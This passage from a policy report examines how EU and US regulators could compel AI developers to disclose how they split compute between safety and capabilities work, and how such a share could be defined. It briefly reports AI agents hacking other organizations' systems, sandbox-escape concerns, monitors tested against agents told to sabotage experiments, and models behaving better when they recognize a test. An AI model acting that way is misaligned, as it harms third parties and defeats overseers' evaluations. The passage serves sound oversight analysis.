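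If the court read the AI Act the same way, a request for "all data on compute allocation" would be vulnerable to challenge. A better request would start from a specific doubt, such as one raised by an employee's report, through the Commission's whistleblower tool, that management had denied the safety team the chips it asked for.

A bigger problem is that the Code doesn't compare safety resources with capabilities work, so a company can argue that its 1,367 million chip-hours for experiments and agents are irrelevant. The AI Office's best reply would be to ask about them as a source of risk. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* notes that the Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. The amount of work that research agents do is evidence of how exposed the company is to that risk, especially if human reviewers can't keep up. This argument works well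 for AI labor but less well for ordinary experiments designed and run by people.

Article 91(3) provides another route, which doesn't depend on doubts about one company's compliance. It allows the Commission to request information that the scientific panel needs for its own tasks, if the request is proportionate. The panel can start this process through a rapporteur if at least a third of its members support it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. On October 9, 2026, the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, the monitorability of models and recursive self-improvement, according to the European Commission. A question about how much research AI models now do would fit well under recursive self-improvement. Fines for failing to answer also apply to this kind of request.

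Trade secrets would affect who sees the figures more than whether the company has to provide them. Article 91 has no exemption for trade secrets, but the Commission has to keep business secrets confidential. However, if the Commission used the sample developer's figures as evidence in proceedings against a rival, the rival's outside lawyers and technical experts, but not its own staff, could normally read them without redactions. The Commission can refuse even the outside lawyers in exceptional cases. The public would probably never see the figures.

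The argument is weaker against companies that haven't signed the Code's safety chapter, such as Meta. They still have to mitigate systemic risk, but they haven't promised to allocate an appropriate amount of compute to safety, so the AI Office would have to justify its need for the figure from the general duty alone. However, Christoph points out that the Commission expects to send these companies more requests than it sends signatories, and to ask for more detail.

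A company that has never logged chip-hours by purpose might also have no figure to give. The AI Office could ask for an estimate and an explanation of the method. It would then need staff who could tell whether the estimate was careful or merely suited the company. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, before the expansion by 38 people that Fortune reported in July.

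### Does the Act reach models that stay inside the company?

If the sample developer's research agents run on a model it has never released, the company could argue that the Act doesn't apply to that model. The text gives it several arguments:

- Article 2(1) applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the market, without mentioning models they merely use.
- Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.
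- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service.
- Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* sets out the opposing case, which depends on the difference between a model and a system. A model becomes part of a system when a company connects it to tools, permissions and an interface, which it must do to make a useful research agent. The Act applies to systems "put into service", which it defines to include a provider's own use in the Union. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system that is put into service. On this reading, giving an agent to researchers in a Paris office could bring an unreleased model under the Act.

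The argument is plausible but has a weakness. Recital 97 also says that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's example of internal use that counts as placing a model on the market has the same limit. A company could say that its research agents are not essential to its current products, but that would be hard to maintain if agents write most of the code behind them.

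Location is another difficulty, because there may be no "own use in the Union" if only staff in California use the agents. The Act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, so sending the agents' results to colleagues there might bring the agents under the Act. But that rule applies to systems, while the duty to manage systemic risk falls on model providers, so the AI Office would again need recital 97 to connect the two.

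*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* reads the exclusions narrowly. It interprets Article 2(8) as covering the work that leads up to a model's first use, including internal use, but not the use itself. For Article 2(6), it borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation, which separates scientific research from product-oriented research by scale and purpose. Scientific research on a chemical involves less than one tonne a year under controlled conditions, while scaling up a production process is product-oriented. Applying this distinction to AI would exempt models built only to study how models go wrong, but not systems for making training more efficient.

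The chemicals comparison has limits, as the commentary acknowledges, because some pure science is done on an enormous scale and basic research often ends up in products. The comparison also complicates calculating a safety share, because models built only for safety research could fall outside the Act while agents that do capabilities research fall inside it. The AI Office might therefore find the numerator, compute used for safety research, harder to examine than the denominator.

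This dispute matters less for a company that already sells a covered model. Such a company is a provider with duties under Article 55, and its safety resources are relevant to those duties whatever the status of its unreleased models. The Commission also treats a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run, so if a model is later released, the duties also cover the months before release. The dispute matters most for questions about work done by a model the company never intends to sell.

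### What the Commission has asked so far

Before its powers took effect, the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic, after both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Later in August it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia, which *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) calls its first regulatory move under the Act.

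In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

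*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that by December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission had asked for more detail on the breaches and on whether they affected organizations in the EU. Publicly, it said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

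None of the reported questions is about compute allocation. The questions on external evaluation come closest, since the Code requires companies to give outside evaluators an adequate compute budget. The investigations could still matter a good deal for allocation because they may settle how far the Act reaches. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Some lawyers argue that the research exclusion puts such testing outside the Act. If the Commission's view prevails, regulators will find it much easier to justify asking how many agents a company runs internally and who supervises them.

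### California and New York

Only California's Attorney General can sue to enforce SB 53's penalties, which for a large frontier developer are up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish or submit a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own safety framework.

To investigate, the Attorney General can issue subpoenas under the state's Government Code. A court will enforce one if the state has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is specific enough, and the information is reasonably relevant. Relevance is the obstacle to demanding allocation figures, because SB 53 imposes no duty on allocation. But if a company had promised in its framework to devote, say, 3% of its compute to safety, the Attorney General would need both the safety compute and the total to check that promise, and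 could demand records of each. The state's lawyers would generally have to keep the answers confidential unless they used them in court.

New York's Attorney General will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for later ones. DIGIT, the office that will receive companies' filings, can make rules to carry out the act, so it could ask every large developer for allocation figures without investigating any of them.

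Courts would limit how far DIGIT could go. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a smoking rule because the agency had made policy that belonged to the legislature. A DIGIT rule would be easiest to defend if it specified the contents of something the statute already requires, such as the summary of risks from internal use. For instance, DIGIT could require each summary to state how many chip-hours agents used and what share of their sessions staff reviewed. That would reveal AI labor to the office, though not to the public. A rule requiring companies to report how they divide all their compute between safety and capabilities would be harder to defend, because it would have much less to do with those summaries.

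### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

The FTC's investigation concerns unfair or deceptive practices. Federal courts apply much the same test of authority, specificity and relevance as California's courts. Allocation would become relevant if a company had misled customers about it. In 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling superhuman AI. The FTC could ask for records to check a promise like that, but it would have to show that the claim mattered to consumers. A vague statement that a company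 "takes safety seriously" would be a poor basis for demanding records of chip-hours.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act gives the agency a broader power to order companies to file special reports about their business, even when it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. It used this power in January 2024 to question Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their AI partnerships. Its 2025 staff report examined commitments to spend investment money on the investor's cloud services. The agency could order the same companies to report their compute by use in a table with common definitions.

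FTC staff would see the answers, and Congress could request them. The agency can't publish trade secrets, but it could release combined figures for the industry. Nothing in the reported subpoenas suggests it is planning such a study.

### Defense Production Act surveys

The Commerce Department could survey developers again under the defense law behind the 2023 order, even if the order is not reinstated. The information must be necessary or appropriate for administering the law, and officials must first define the survey's purpose and confirm that no other agency already has adequate data. Refusing to answer can be a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The survey power expires unless Congress renews it, so it would have to be in force when the survey went out.

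A survey could legally cover a lot. Officials could justify it by saying they need to know how much computing capacity the defense industry could call on in an emergency, and what that capacity is being used for now. A question about research agents would fit that purpose fairly well, and one about safety research less so. The answers would normally stay within the government, and the current administration has shown no interest in allocation figures.

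### Congress from January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. A committee's subpoena must have a valid legislative purpose and concern a subject within the committee's remit. A bill requiring developers to disclose the share of their compute they devote to safety would easily provide that purpose, and a hearing on whether such a bill is needed might too.

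In July 2024, five senators wrote to ask OpenAI whether it would keep its 20% promise. Sam Altman, its chief executive, then said the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. He didn't say what counted as safety or publish a breakdown. A committee could use subpoenas to request the internal documents behind such a statement and question the people who wrote them.

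A company has no automatic right to withhold trade secrets from Congress, and a committee can publish what it receives. Congress is therefore the most likely of these bodies to make an allocation figure public, although companies usually negotiate over confidentiality first.

A committee's subpoena power has two practical weaknesses. A subpoena for documents covers existing records and doesn't normally force a company to create new ones, so a committee might receive budget slides from three companies that each define safety differently. Enforcement can also be slow. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute a company for contempt, and the alternative is usually a lawsuit.

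### Which power is most likely to work?

The order below is a judgment based on each body's legal reach and how likely the body seems to be to use its power for this purpose. The second and third places are close. On legal reach alone, a defense survey would rank much higher.

| Rank | Power | Legal test | Who would see the answer | Likelihood of reaching compute allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
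| 1 | Congressional subpoena | Valid legislative purpose, within the committee's remit | The committee, and possibly the public | Moderate; could cover the whole division, if a committee chair cares enough |
| 2 | EU Article 91 request | Necessary for assessing compliance, or for the scientific panel's work | AI Office, its experts and, in some proceedings, a rival's outside lawyers | Moderate for safety compute and AI labor, low for the whole division |
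| 3 | FTC order or subpoena | Within its authority, specific and reasonably relevant | FTC staff, and Congress on request | Low to moderate; a 6(b) study could produce comparable figures |
| 4 | New York rule | Within the power the RAISE Act delegates | DIGIT, and agencies it shares with | Low for the whole division, better for AI labor |
| 5 | Defense Production Act survey | Necessary or appropriate for administering the law | Federal officials | Low under the current administration |
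| 6 | California subpoena | Authorized, specific and reasonably relevant | Attorney General's staff, and possibly a court | Low, unless a company has made a public promise about compute |

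## Who has proposed disclosing the safety share, and can it be defined?

Researchers have proposed minimum shares for AI safety since at least 2023, and OpenAI promised one. Fewer people have asked developers to report how they divide their compute, and a detailed proposal for measuring AI labor has no separate entry for safety. A safety share can be defined, but depending on the definition, the sample developer could report anything from 2% to about 12% without changing how it uses its chips.

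### Minimum shares

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. They cited estimates that 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. Their target is a share of spending, so it covers salaries as well as compute. They describe a third as comparable to the funding for capabilities, but that is true only if a good part of the budget goes to neither, because capabilities would get twice as much as safety if they received all the rest.

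Bengio and colleagues also want governments to monitor supercomputer use and to require developers to register key information about frontier models. They don't ask companies to report the share. A government could adopt all these recommendations and still not know whether any company had met the target.

In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its compute for its Superalignment team to use over four years, but about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received it.

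Even a fully honored pledge could have shrunk to a small share of the developer's compute. If the sample developer had 50,000 H100s when it made the same promise, a fifth would be 10,000 chips, only 2.5% of the 400,000 it has now. It is also unclear whether "secured" included chips on order. Sam Altman's broader restatement in 2024 applied to a much larger total, but it also counted safety work done anywhere in the company.

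*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) summarizes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. The proposal would set minimum compute shares for customers and for "transparent" safety research, limit which model a company can use for research, and set a monthly ceiling on risk. Requiring transparency makes the safety minimum easier to enforce, because outsiders need to see the research to check whether it is about safety.

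The group's Plan A recommends "total research transparency", which would reveal far more than the safety share but would also expose companies' algorithmic secrets. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes the plan as an arms control deal in which the US and China would jointly regulate frontier AI development.

### Public figures and confidential reports

Other proposals call for developers to disclose compute figures but don't set a minimum. The Foundation Model Transparency Index includes a question about teams, Dean and Larsen propose a workload log, and Charnock and colleagues want figures on internal use, though those figures would not separate safety from capabilities.

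Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research. The one closest to compute allocation is their twelfth, the distribution of compute usage. A company would report the FLOP it used for each of seven activities:

- pre-training
- mid-training
- post-training
- evaluation
- experimentation
- internal inference, such as coding and research agents
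- external deployment

This would show AI labor, which the EU's documentation form doesn't cover. For example, if internal inference grew much faster than inference for customers, that would suggest the company was automating its research rather than just selling more.

But it would not show the safety share. The sample developer's 105 million chip-hours of safety work would be spread across evaluation, experimentation and internal inference, and mixed with capabilities work in each. The company would need to label every job by purpose as well as activity.

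Chan and colleagues want to know whether AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research. They would find out in other ways, by comparing how well AI models perform on the two kinds of research tasks and by surveying staff on different teams about how much time AI saves them. They would also break down headcount by team.

They think companies could report the distribution of compute without much trouble, because companies already track compute closely to manage costs. Most of the remaining work would be classifying the compute. One program could label the jobs researchers submit to a cluster, and another could label the logs of agents' work.

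They rate the figures as highly sensitive because competitors could learn how much compute a company has and how productive its research is. So they recommend that governments develop confidential reporting, possibly with industry-wide totals. Totals would protect companies but also hide which ones give safety the smallest share. If three equally large developers gave safety 1%, 3% and 14% of their compute, the industry figure would be 6%.

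Some data on AI labor is already public. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic has reported on the role of AI in its development work and the resources used, and OpenAI has reported how its researchers use coding agents on different tasks. Neither company has said what value of any metric would make it limit automation.

### The calls to slow down

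The best-known proposals of 2026 are about the speed of AI development. In July, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported on the request the day after publication, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and it has since reached 1,386 signatories. *Pacing the Frontier* doesn't mention compute allocation or figures for AI labor, although a tool for pacing automated research would probably need both.

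In a September letter, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on developers to agree on their own pacing framework (New York State Assembly, 2026). They asked companies to cooperate until progress on safety has demonstrably overtaken the race for capabilities. A company could not meet that condition by showing that it had spent more on safety, because the condition depends on results.

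Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his first pacing proposal the same month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction of our efforts" to AI's risks, but he did not give the fraction. (Anthropic's 6% estimate for a week in July covers only AI R&D compute.) His plan relies on outside evaluators who would work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's, and check whether it follows its safety practices and commitments. They could probably find out how the company divides its compute, but the plan states no duty to report it.

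In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Disclosing compute allocation is not one of them.

Anthropic also adopted a small speed limit of its own. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could become longer. Critics focused on how short it is. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) called the offer inadequate, and Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) argued for pausing AI R&D as soon as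 possible.

Under the rule, Anthropic can use a new model for safety research on day one and for capabilities research on day 15, so it has to distinguish the two kinds of research. A company that can apply this distinction to its own staff should also be able to use it to classify its compute and calculate a safety share.

| Proposal | What it asks for | Compute allocation | AI labor |
|---|---|---|---|
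| Bengio and colleagues | A third of AI R&D budgets for safety and ethical use | No, the target is in money | No |
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge | A fifth of the compute secured by then for one research effort | A promised minimum, with no report | No |
| AI Futures Project, as Gan describes it | Minimum shares for customers and transparent safety research | A required minimum | A limit on the model used for research |
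| Foundation Model Transparency Index | A public figure for each team behind a model | Yes, for one model | No |
| Charnock and colleagues | Public summaries, with details for regulators | No | Partly, as a ratio |
| Chan and colleagues | Confidential reports to governments | Yes, but with no line for safety | Yes |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Government support for pacing tools | No | No |
| Amodei's five principles | Legislation on risk, testing, evaluators and speed | Not among the five | Not among the five |

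### What counts as safety work?

A reasonable starting definition of safety work is research, testing or training that a developer does mainly to find, understand or reduce the harm its models could cause. It is difficult to judge what counts as "mainly", but a developer can make this more objective by recording the purpose of each job when it approves the compute, before anyone knows the results.

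Definitions of safety work differ in breadth. OpenAI's 2023 pledge covered one problem, the control of superhuman AI. Bengio and colleagues list nine areas, including honesty, robustness, interpretability, bias reduction and defenses against AI-enabled attacks. A project to represent the values of different populations would count toward their one-third target but not toward OpenAI's 20%.

In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains its model to give answers like the preferred ones. The same process can teach a model to write clearer emails and to refuse to help with a weapon. A company would do much of this training even if it cared only about sales, since customers don't want a rude or confusing chatbot. The fairest method is probably to divide the compute in proportion to the data. If the sample developer used 70 million chip-hours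 for preference training, and half the comparisons were about harmful requests or honesty, it would count 35 million chip-hours as safety.

**Interpretability** research studies what happens inside a model, and Bengio and colleagues count it as safety. But if a team finds what inside a model makes it tend to give up on long tasks, the training team can use that discovery to make a more capable agent. It seems right to count the original research as safety, if that was its purpose, and the compute for the improved training as capabilities. Reclassifying the research afterward would penalize a safety team for a useful discovery.

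Gan, an economist, calls such benefits "spillovers". In Gan's model, a regulator loses little by fixing the allocation before knowing how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capabilities. Any detailed report should therefore list interpretability separately, so that readers can judge how much of the safety total could also advance capabilities.

Some evaluations serve both safety and capabilities work. A test of hacking skills can show that a model is too dangerous to release, and it can also show researchers which of two training methods makes a model better at hacking. Bengio and colleagues include tests of general abilities such as long-term planning, which a company would want to measure anyway to improve its products. One solution is to count as safety work the runs that a company's safety framework requires and any follow-up to them, and to count as capabilities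 work the tests that researchers run while tuning a model.

Many developers run automated checks on what customers ask their models to do. Building a better monitor is safety research, but running it on every conversation is closer to an operating cost. Monitoring grows with the number of customers, so if it counted as safety compute, a company with a popular product could report an increase while its research teams got no extra compute.

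**General research agents.** An agent might repair software that every team uses, then run a safety experiment. The developer can easily label the experiment, but the repair has no single purpose. Suppose agents used 100 million of the sample developer's chip-hours on shared tools. The developer's safety share would be 6% of the compute not used to serve customers if it counted none of this work as safety, and almost 12% if it counted all of it because safety researchers also use the tools. A separate "shared" category would let the developer report this work without doing either.

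### From 2% to 12%

The sample developer uses 3.5 billion chip-hours a year, half of them to serve customers. The 35 million chip-hours of safety fine-tuning in the table below come from the preference training example, and the developer had previously counted them as ordinary training. The table also assumes that the developer used 35 million of its 105 million chip-hours of safety work to evaluate all its models, that these evaluations also guided capabilities research, and that 70 million chip-hours from the half used to serve customers went to monitoring them.

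| What the developer counts as safety | Chip-hours | Share of all compute | Share excluding customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and testing, without the dual-purpose evaluations | 70 million | 2% | 4% |
| Research and testing | 105 million | 3% | 6% |
| Research, testing and safety fine-tuning | 140 million | 4% | 8% |
| All of these and monitoring | 210 million | 6% | 11.5% |

The last percentage is 11.5% rather than 12% because monitoring compute has to be added to the total as well as to the safety compute. Otherwise the developer would divide compute that includes monitoring by a total that excludes it.

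All of these figures describe the same company in the same year. If a news story reported that the company had "doubled its safety share from 3% to 6%", the company could have doubled its safety research or only stopped including customer use in its total compute.

Readers also can't fix the problem with a standard conversion, because the share of compute that customers use varies between developers. Customers use half of the sample developer's compute, so excluding them doubles its safety share. Gan reports that in one frontier developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of compute spending was for uses other than serving paying customers. If safety took 3% of that company's total, excluding customers would raise the share only to about 4%.

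The total that excludes compute used to serve customers is better for comparing safety with capabilities, because safety's share of it doesn't fall when a product becomes popular. Including that compute shows what share of all its chips a company uses for safety. If a developer published the underlying amounts, readers could calculate both shares.

### Compute, money, staff or agent-hours?

The unit can change the answer as much as the definition does. Suppose the sample developer employs 2,000 researchers and engineers, 200 of them on safety, at a cost of $1 million each per year. Compute costs $2 per chip-hour. Its safety teams also use 10 million of their chip-hours for agents that run on a small, cheap model, while its capabilities teams use 137 million for agents on its largest one. A chip-hour produces 10 hours of work by the small agent but only two by the large one. Excluding customer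 service, the shares are:

| Unit | Safety | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 105 million chip-hours | 1,752 million chip-hours | 6% |
| Money | $410 million | $5.5 billion | 7% |
| Staff | 200 people | 2,000 people | 10% |
| Agent-hours | 100 million hours | 374 million hours | 27% |

Agent-hours make the safety share look largest, but they are the least useful measure. An hour of work from a small model is worth less than an hour from a large one, and an agent that runs twice as fast does more in the same time. The chip-hours that agents use are a better measure of AI labor. By this measure, safety teams get 10 million out of 147 million, or 7%, which is much closer to the other figures. Chip-hours are also imperfect because a more efficient model does more work with each one, but a company can't increase them by switching to a worse model.

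Staff numbers are the easiest to collect, because human resources departments already have them. But these numbers leave out work done by AI, as the staff-hours target in the EU Code's second draft did.

Measuring in money combines people and compute in one figure, and companies already have to keep accounts. It is the only unit here that could show whether the developer meets the one-third target. To meet it, safety spending would have to rise from $410 million to about $1.8 billion. But spending depends on prices. A developer with a large discount on chips would report spending less on experiments than a rival doing the same work.

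Chan and colleagues propose a related measure, compute's share of all AI R&D spending, which should rise as AI takes over work from people. It is 64% for the sample developer, which could also calculate it separately for each kind of research. Compute is 51% of its safety spending and 65% of its capabilities spending, so its safety work depends more on people. This could mean safety researchers can't get enough chips, or that their work doesn't need as many.

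The second explanation is a serious reason not to rely on compute alone. Bengio and colleagues argue that the technical problems of safety, unlike those of capabilities, will not be solved just by training bigger models with more compute. A team working out how to detect deception may need good ideas and a modest cluster, so 6% of the compute and 10% of the staff could be a sensible division for it. Compute is still the best single unit for a developer whose own models do much of the research, because both AI labor and experiments consume it, but a report should give staff numbers alongside it.

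### Would companies just relabel their work?

A target for the safety share, like the one that the EU Code's drafters dropped, gives companies a reason to label more of their work as safety. For example, Bengio and colleagues list robustness as safety research. Robustness means that a model behaves predictably in unfamiliar situations, which customers also want from an agent. Bengio and colleagues note that some aspects of robustness improve as models grow, so a company determined to reach a target could present its largest training run as robustness research.

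Fixed categories would prevent the crudest versions of this. A rule could say that making a model larger never counts as safety, whatever the stated purpose. It could also require a company that changes its categories to recalculate earlier figures, as companies do when they change accounting methods. If the sample developer reclassified 35 million chip-hours of fine-tuning as safety this year, it would have to add the equivalent amount to last year's figure, and the apparent growth from 6% to 8% would disappear.

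Evaluators could also check a sample of jobs. Suppose they chose 200 jobs labeled as safety, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its compute, and found that 30 were capabilities work. This would suggest that 15% of the compute labeled as safety was mislabeled, so the safety share would fall from 6% to about 5%. Sampling would take much less work than reviewing every job and would give companies a reason to label their work carefully.

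These precautions work better for trends than for comparisons between companies. A developer that used a generous definition from the start could keep it every year and report a consistent but inflated share, though its figures would still show if safety's share fell by half. Chan and colleagues warn that figures from different companies may not be comparable because their research processes differ. They also note that, to avoid government intervention, companies could understate how much they have automated.

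The strongest reply to the relabeling objection is to have companies report a full table of compute uses, not only the safety percentage. A company would then have no single number to improve, and readers who disagreed with its categories could add up the rows differently. Relabeling would also be harder to hide, because any chip-hours moved to safety would have to come out of another row.

Gan's model gives another reason to want the other rows. It starts with a developer that gives 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if nothing changes. Two of its alternatives have nearly the same safety share:

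| | Capabilities | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers give up compute | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Capabilities research gives up compute | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 55% |

In the last row, the chance of catastrophe is lower even though safety gets slightly less compute, because capabilities advance more slowly and safety research has more time to catch up. The result assumes that customers cannot use the compute left free when capabilities research is finished. The probabilities come from a scenario built on risk judgments and are not forecasts. Still, someone who saw only the safety column would think the two policies were almost identical.

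### Effort and results

A safety share measures how much of its compute a company spends on safety, not how much it learns from that work. A company that spent 20% of its compute on badly designed safety experiments could learn less than one that spent 5% well, but a public ranking by share would place the first company higher.

This objection is correct, so the share can't measure how safe a company's models are. An alternative is to measure results directly. Chan and colleagues suggest, for instance, testing how often a company's monitoring catches an AI agent that researchers have told to sabotage experiments. If one developer catches 95% of attempts and another catches 60%, that difference is more informative than a difference of a few percentage points in their safety shares.

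A good test score can be misleading because models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them and may behave better as a result. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about safety research in general, which may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because it is harder to tell whether it is working. Chip-hours counted from a company's job records don't depend on how a model behaves in a test, although someone still has to classify the jobs correctly.

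The timing of safety research also matters. In Gan's model, a developer that concentrates this research early, while its models are less capable, lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51%, compared with 58% if it keeps the share constant at the same cost to customers. Early research helps because it protects against everything that comes afterward. An annual average would hide this difference, so quarterly figures would be more useful while capabilities are changing quickly.

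Quarterly figures could also give an earlier warning than test results. If the sample developer halved its safety compute in January, its test results might look no worse until it trained another model, but the cut would appear in its first-quarter figures.

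## What would amended rules have to say?

An amended rule would have to require developers to count all the compute they use, break the total down by purpose and file the result on a fixed schedule. No pending bill or consultation appears to propose this. The EU could come closest without new legislation, by revising its Code of Practice. A New York agency could require part of it, while California and Congress would have to pass a law.

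The times below are estimates based on how long similar changes have taken.

| Route | Who decides | Likely time | Related work under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: allocation table in the Code's Model Report | AI Office and signatories, then the Commission and member states' Board assess it | 9–12 months | Signatory Taskforce meetings, on other topics |
| EU: delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | About a year | Study on measuring energy use |
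| EU: amended Act | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | 8 months to 3 years | None known on allocation |
| California: required contents for the internal-use summary | Legislature and governor | In force January 2028 at the earliest | Department of Technology recommendations, due by January 1, 2027 |
| New York: agency rule | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | 6–12 months | None known on allocation |
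| Federal: statute | Congress and the president | A year or more | FRONTIER Act and Senate talks |
| Federal: revived reporting rule | President and Commerce Department | About a year | None known |

### The EU's options

The AI Act gives the Commission two relevant powers to pass delegated acts. Article 53(5) covers only methods of measurement, so the Commission could use it to make existing training figures comparable but not to add a new one. Article 53(6) lets the Commission amend Annex XI, the list of what providers must document, in light of technological developments. Research agents that use large amounts of compute are a good example of one.

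The annex concerns the documentation of a model, including its training and testing. The Commission could reasonably add compute for the experiments, agent work and safety tests that went into each model. It would have more trouble adding compute for customers or for alignment research unconnected to any model, because a delegated act can't change the essential elements of a law. It would also need a method for dividing one experiment's compute among several models. Parliament and the Council would then have three months to object, and could extend this by another three.

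Revising the Code avoids most of these problems. Signatories already promise appropriate resources for managing risk and describe their evaluators' resources in the Model Report, so a table of chip-hours would make an existing commitment more precise. The first Code took a little over nine months, from the opening meeting in September 2024 to publication, and the Signatory Taskforce could agree on a template in less time. But the Code is voluntary, so Meta could ignore the table and a current signatory could leave rather than fill it in.

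An amended Act would bind everyone. The original Act took more than three years from proposal to law, while the Digital Omnibus took about eight months. Governments rushed the Omnibus because deadlines were approaching, but an allocation table wouldn't have that pressure behind it.

### California and New York

The simplest amendment to California's law would specify what the confidential summary of internal-use risk must include. Adding an eleventh topic to the public framework would be weaker, because a company could describe its "approach" to allocating compute without giving a figure.

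The Department of Technology's annual recommendations may not help much. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists only one subject for them, the definitions of who is covered, so a legislator would probably have to raise the issue of allocation separately. The bill took about a year from introduction to taking effect, so one introduced in early 2027 could apply from January 2028.

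SB 813, which California enacted in September 2026, could help with checking the figures. It creates a voluntary framework for organizations that independently assess AI systems and models. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the law takes effect on January 1 and provides for working groups to help identify safety standards. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reports that Newsom signed it with a second bill on audits. A working group could write a standard for checking compute records, although the law is about assessing systems and models rather than company-wide budgets. Neither the law nor the standard would require a developer to produce a return.

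In New York, DIGIT could specify by rule what the internal-use summary must contain, after at least 60 days of public comment. The case law on agency powers suggests this would work better for AI labor than for the whole division of compute, which would need an amendment. The pending bill on third-party verifiers expires with the current legislature at the end of December, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. They could add an allocation return and have the verifier check it.

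Illinois may be a better starting point for verification. Its law requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. If Illinois added an allocation return to the law, the auditor would already be in place to check it.

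### What Congress is considering

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on July 23, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced.

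The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no compute-allocation item, but it nearly requires one part of the calculation. It classifies developers partly by their "AI-related development expenditures" over 36 months. The threshold is $1 billion for the large tier and $10 billion for the very large tier. These expenditures include development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, so a developer could move money from evaluation to training without changing its total. The sample developer spends $5.5 billion a year on research staff and compute, or $16.5 billion in 36 months, which would put it in the very large tier if its revenue exceeded $5 billion over the same period.

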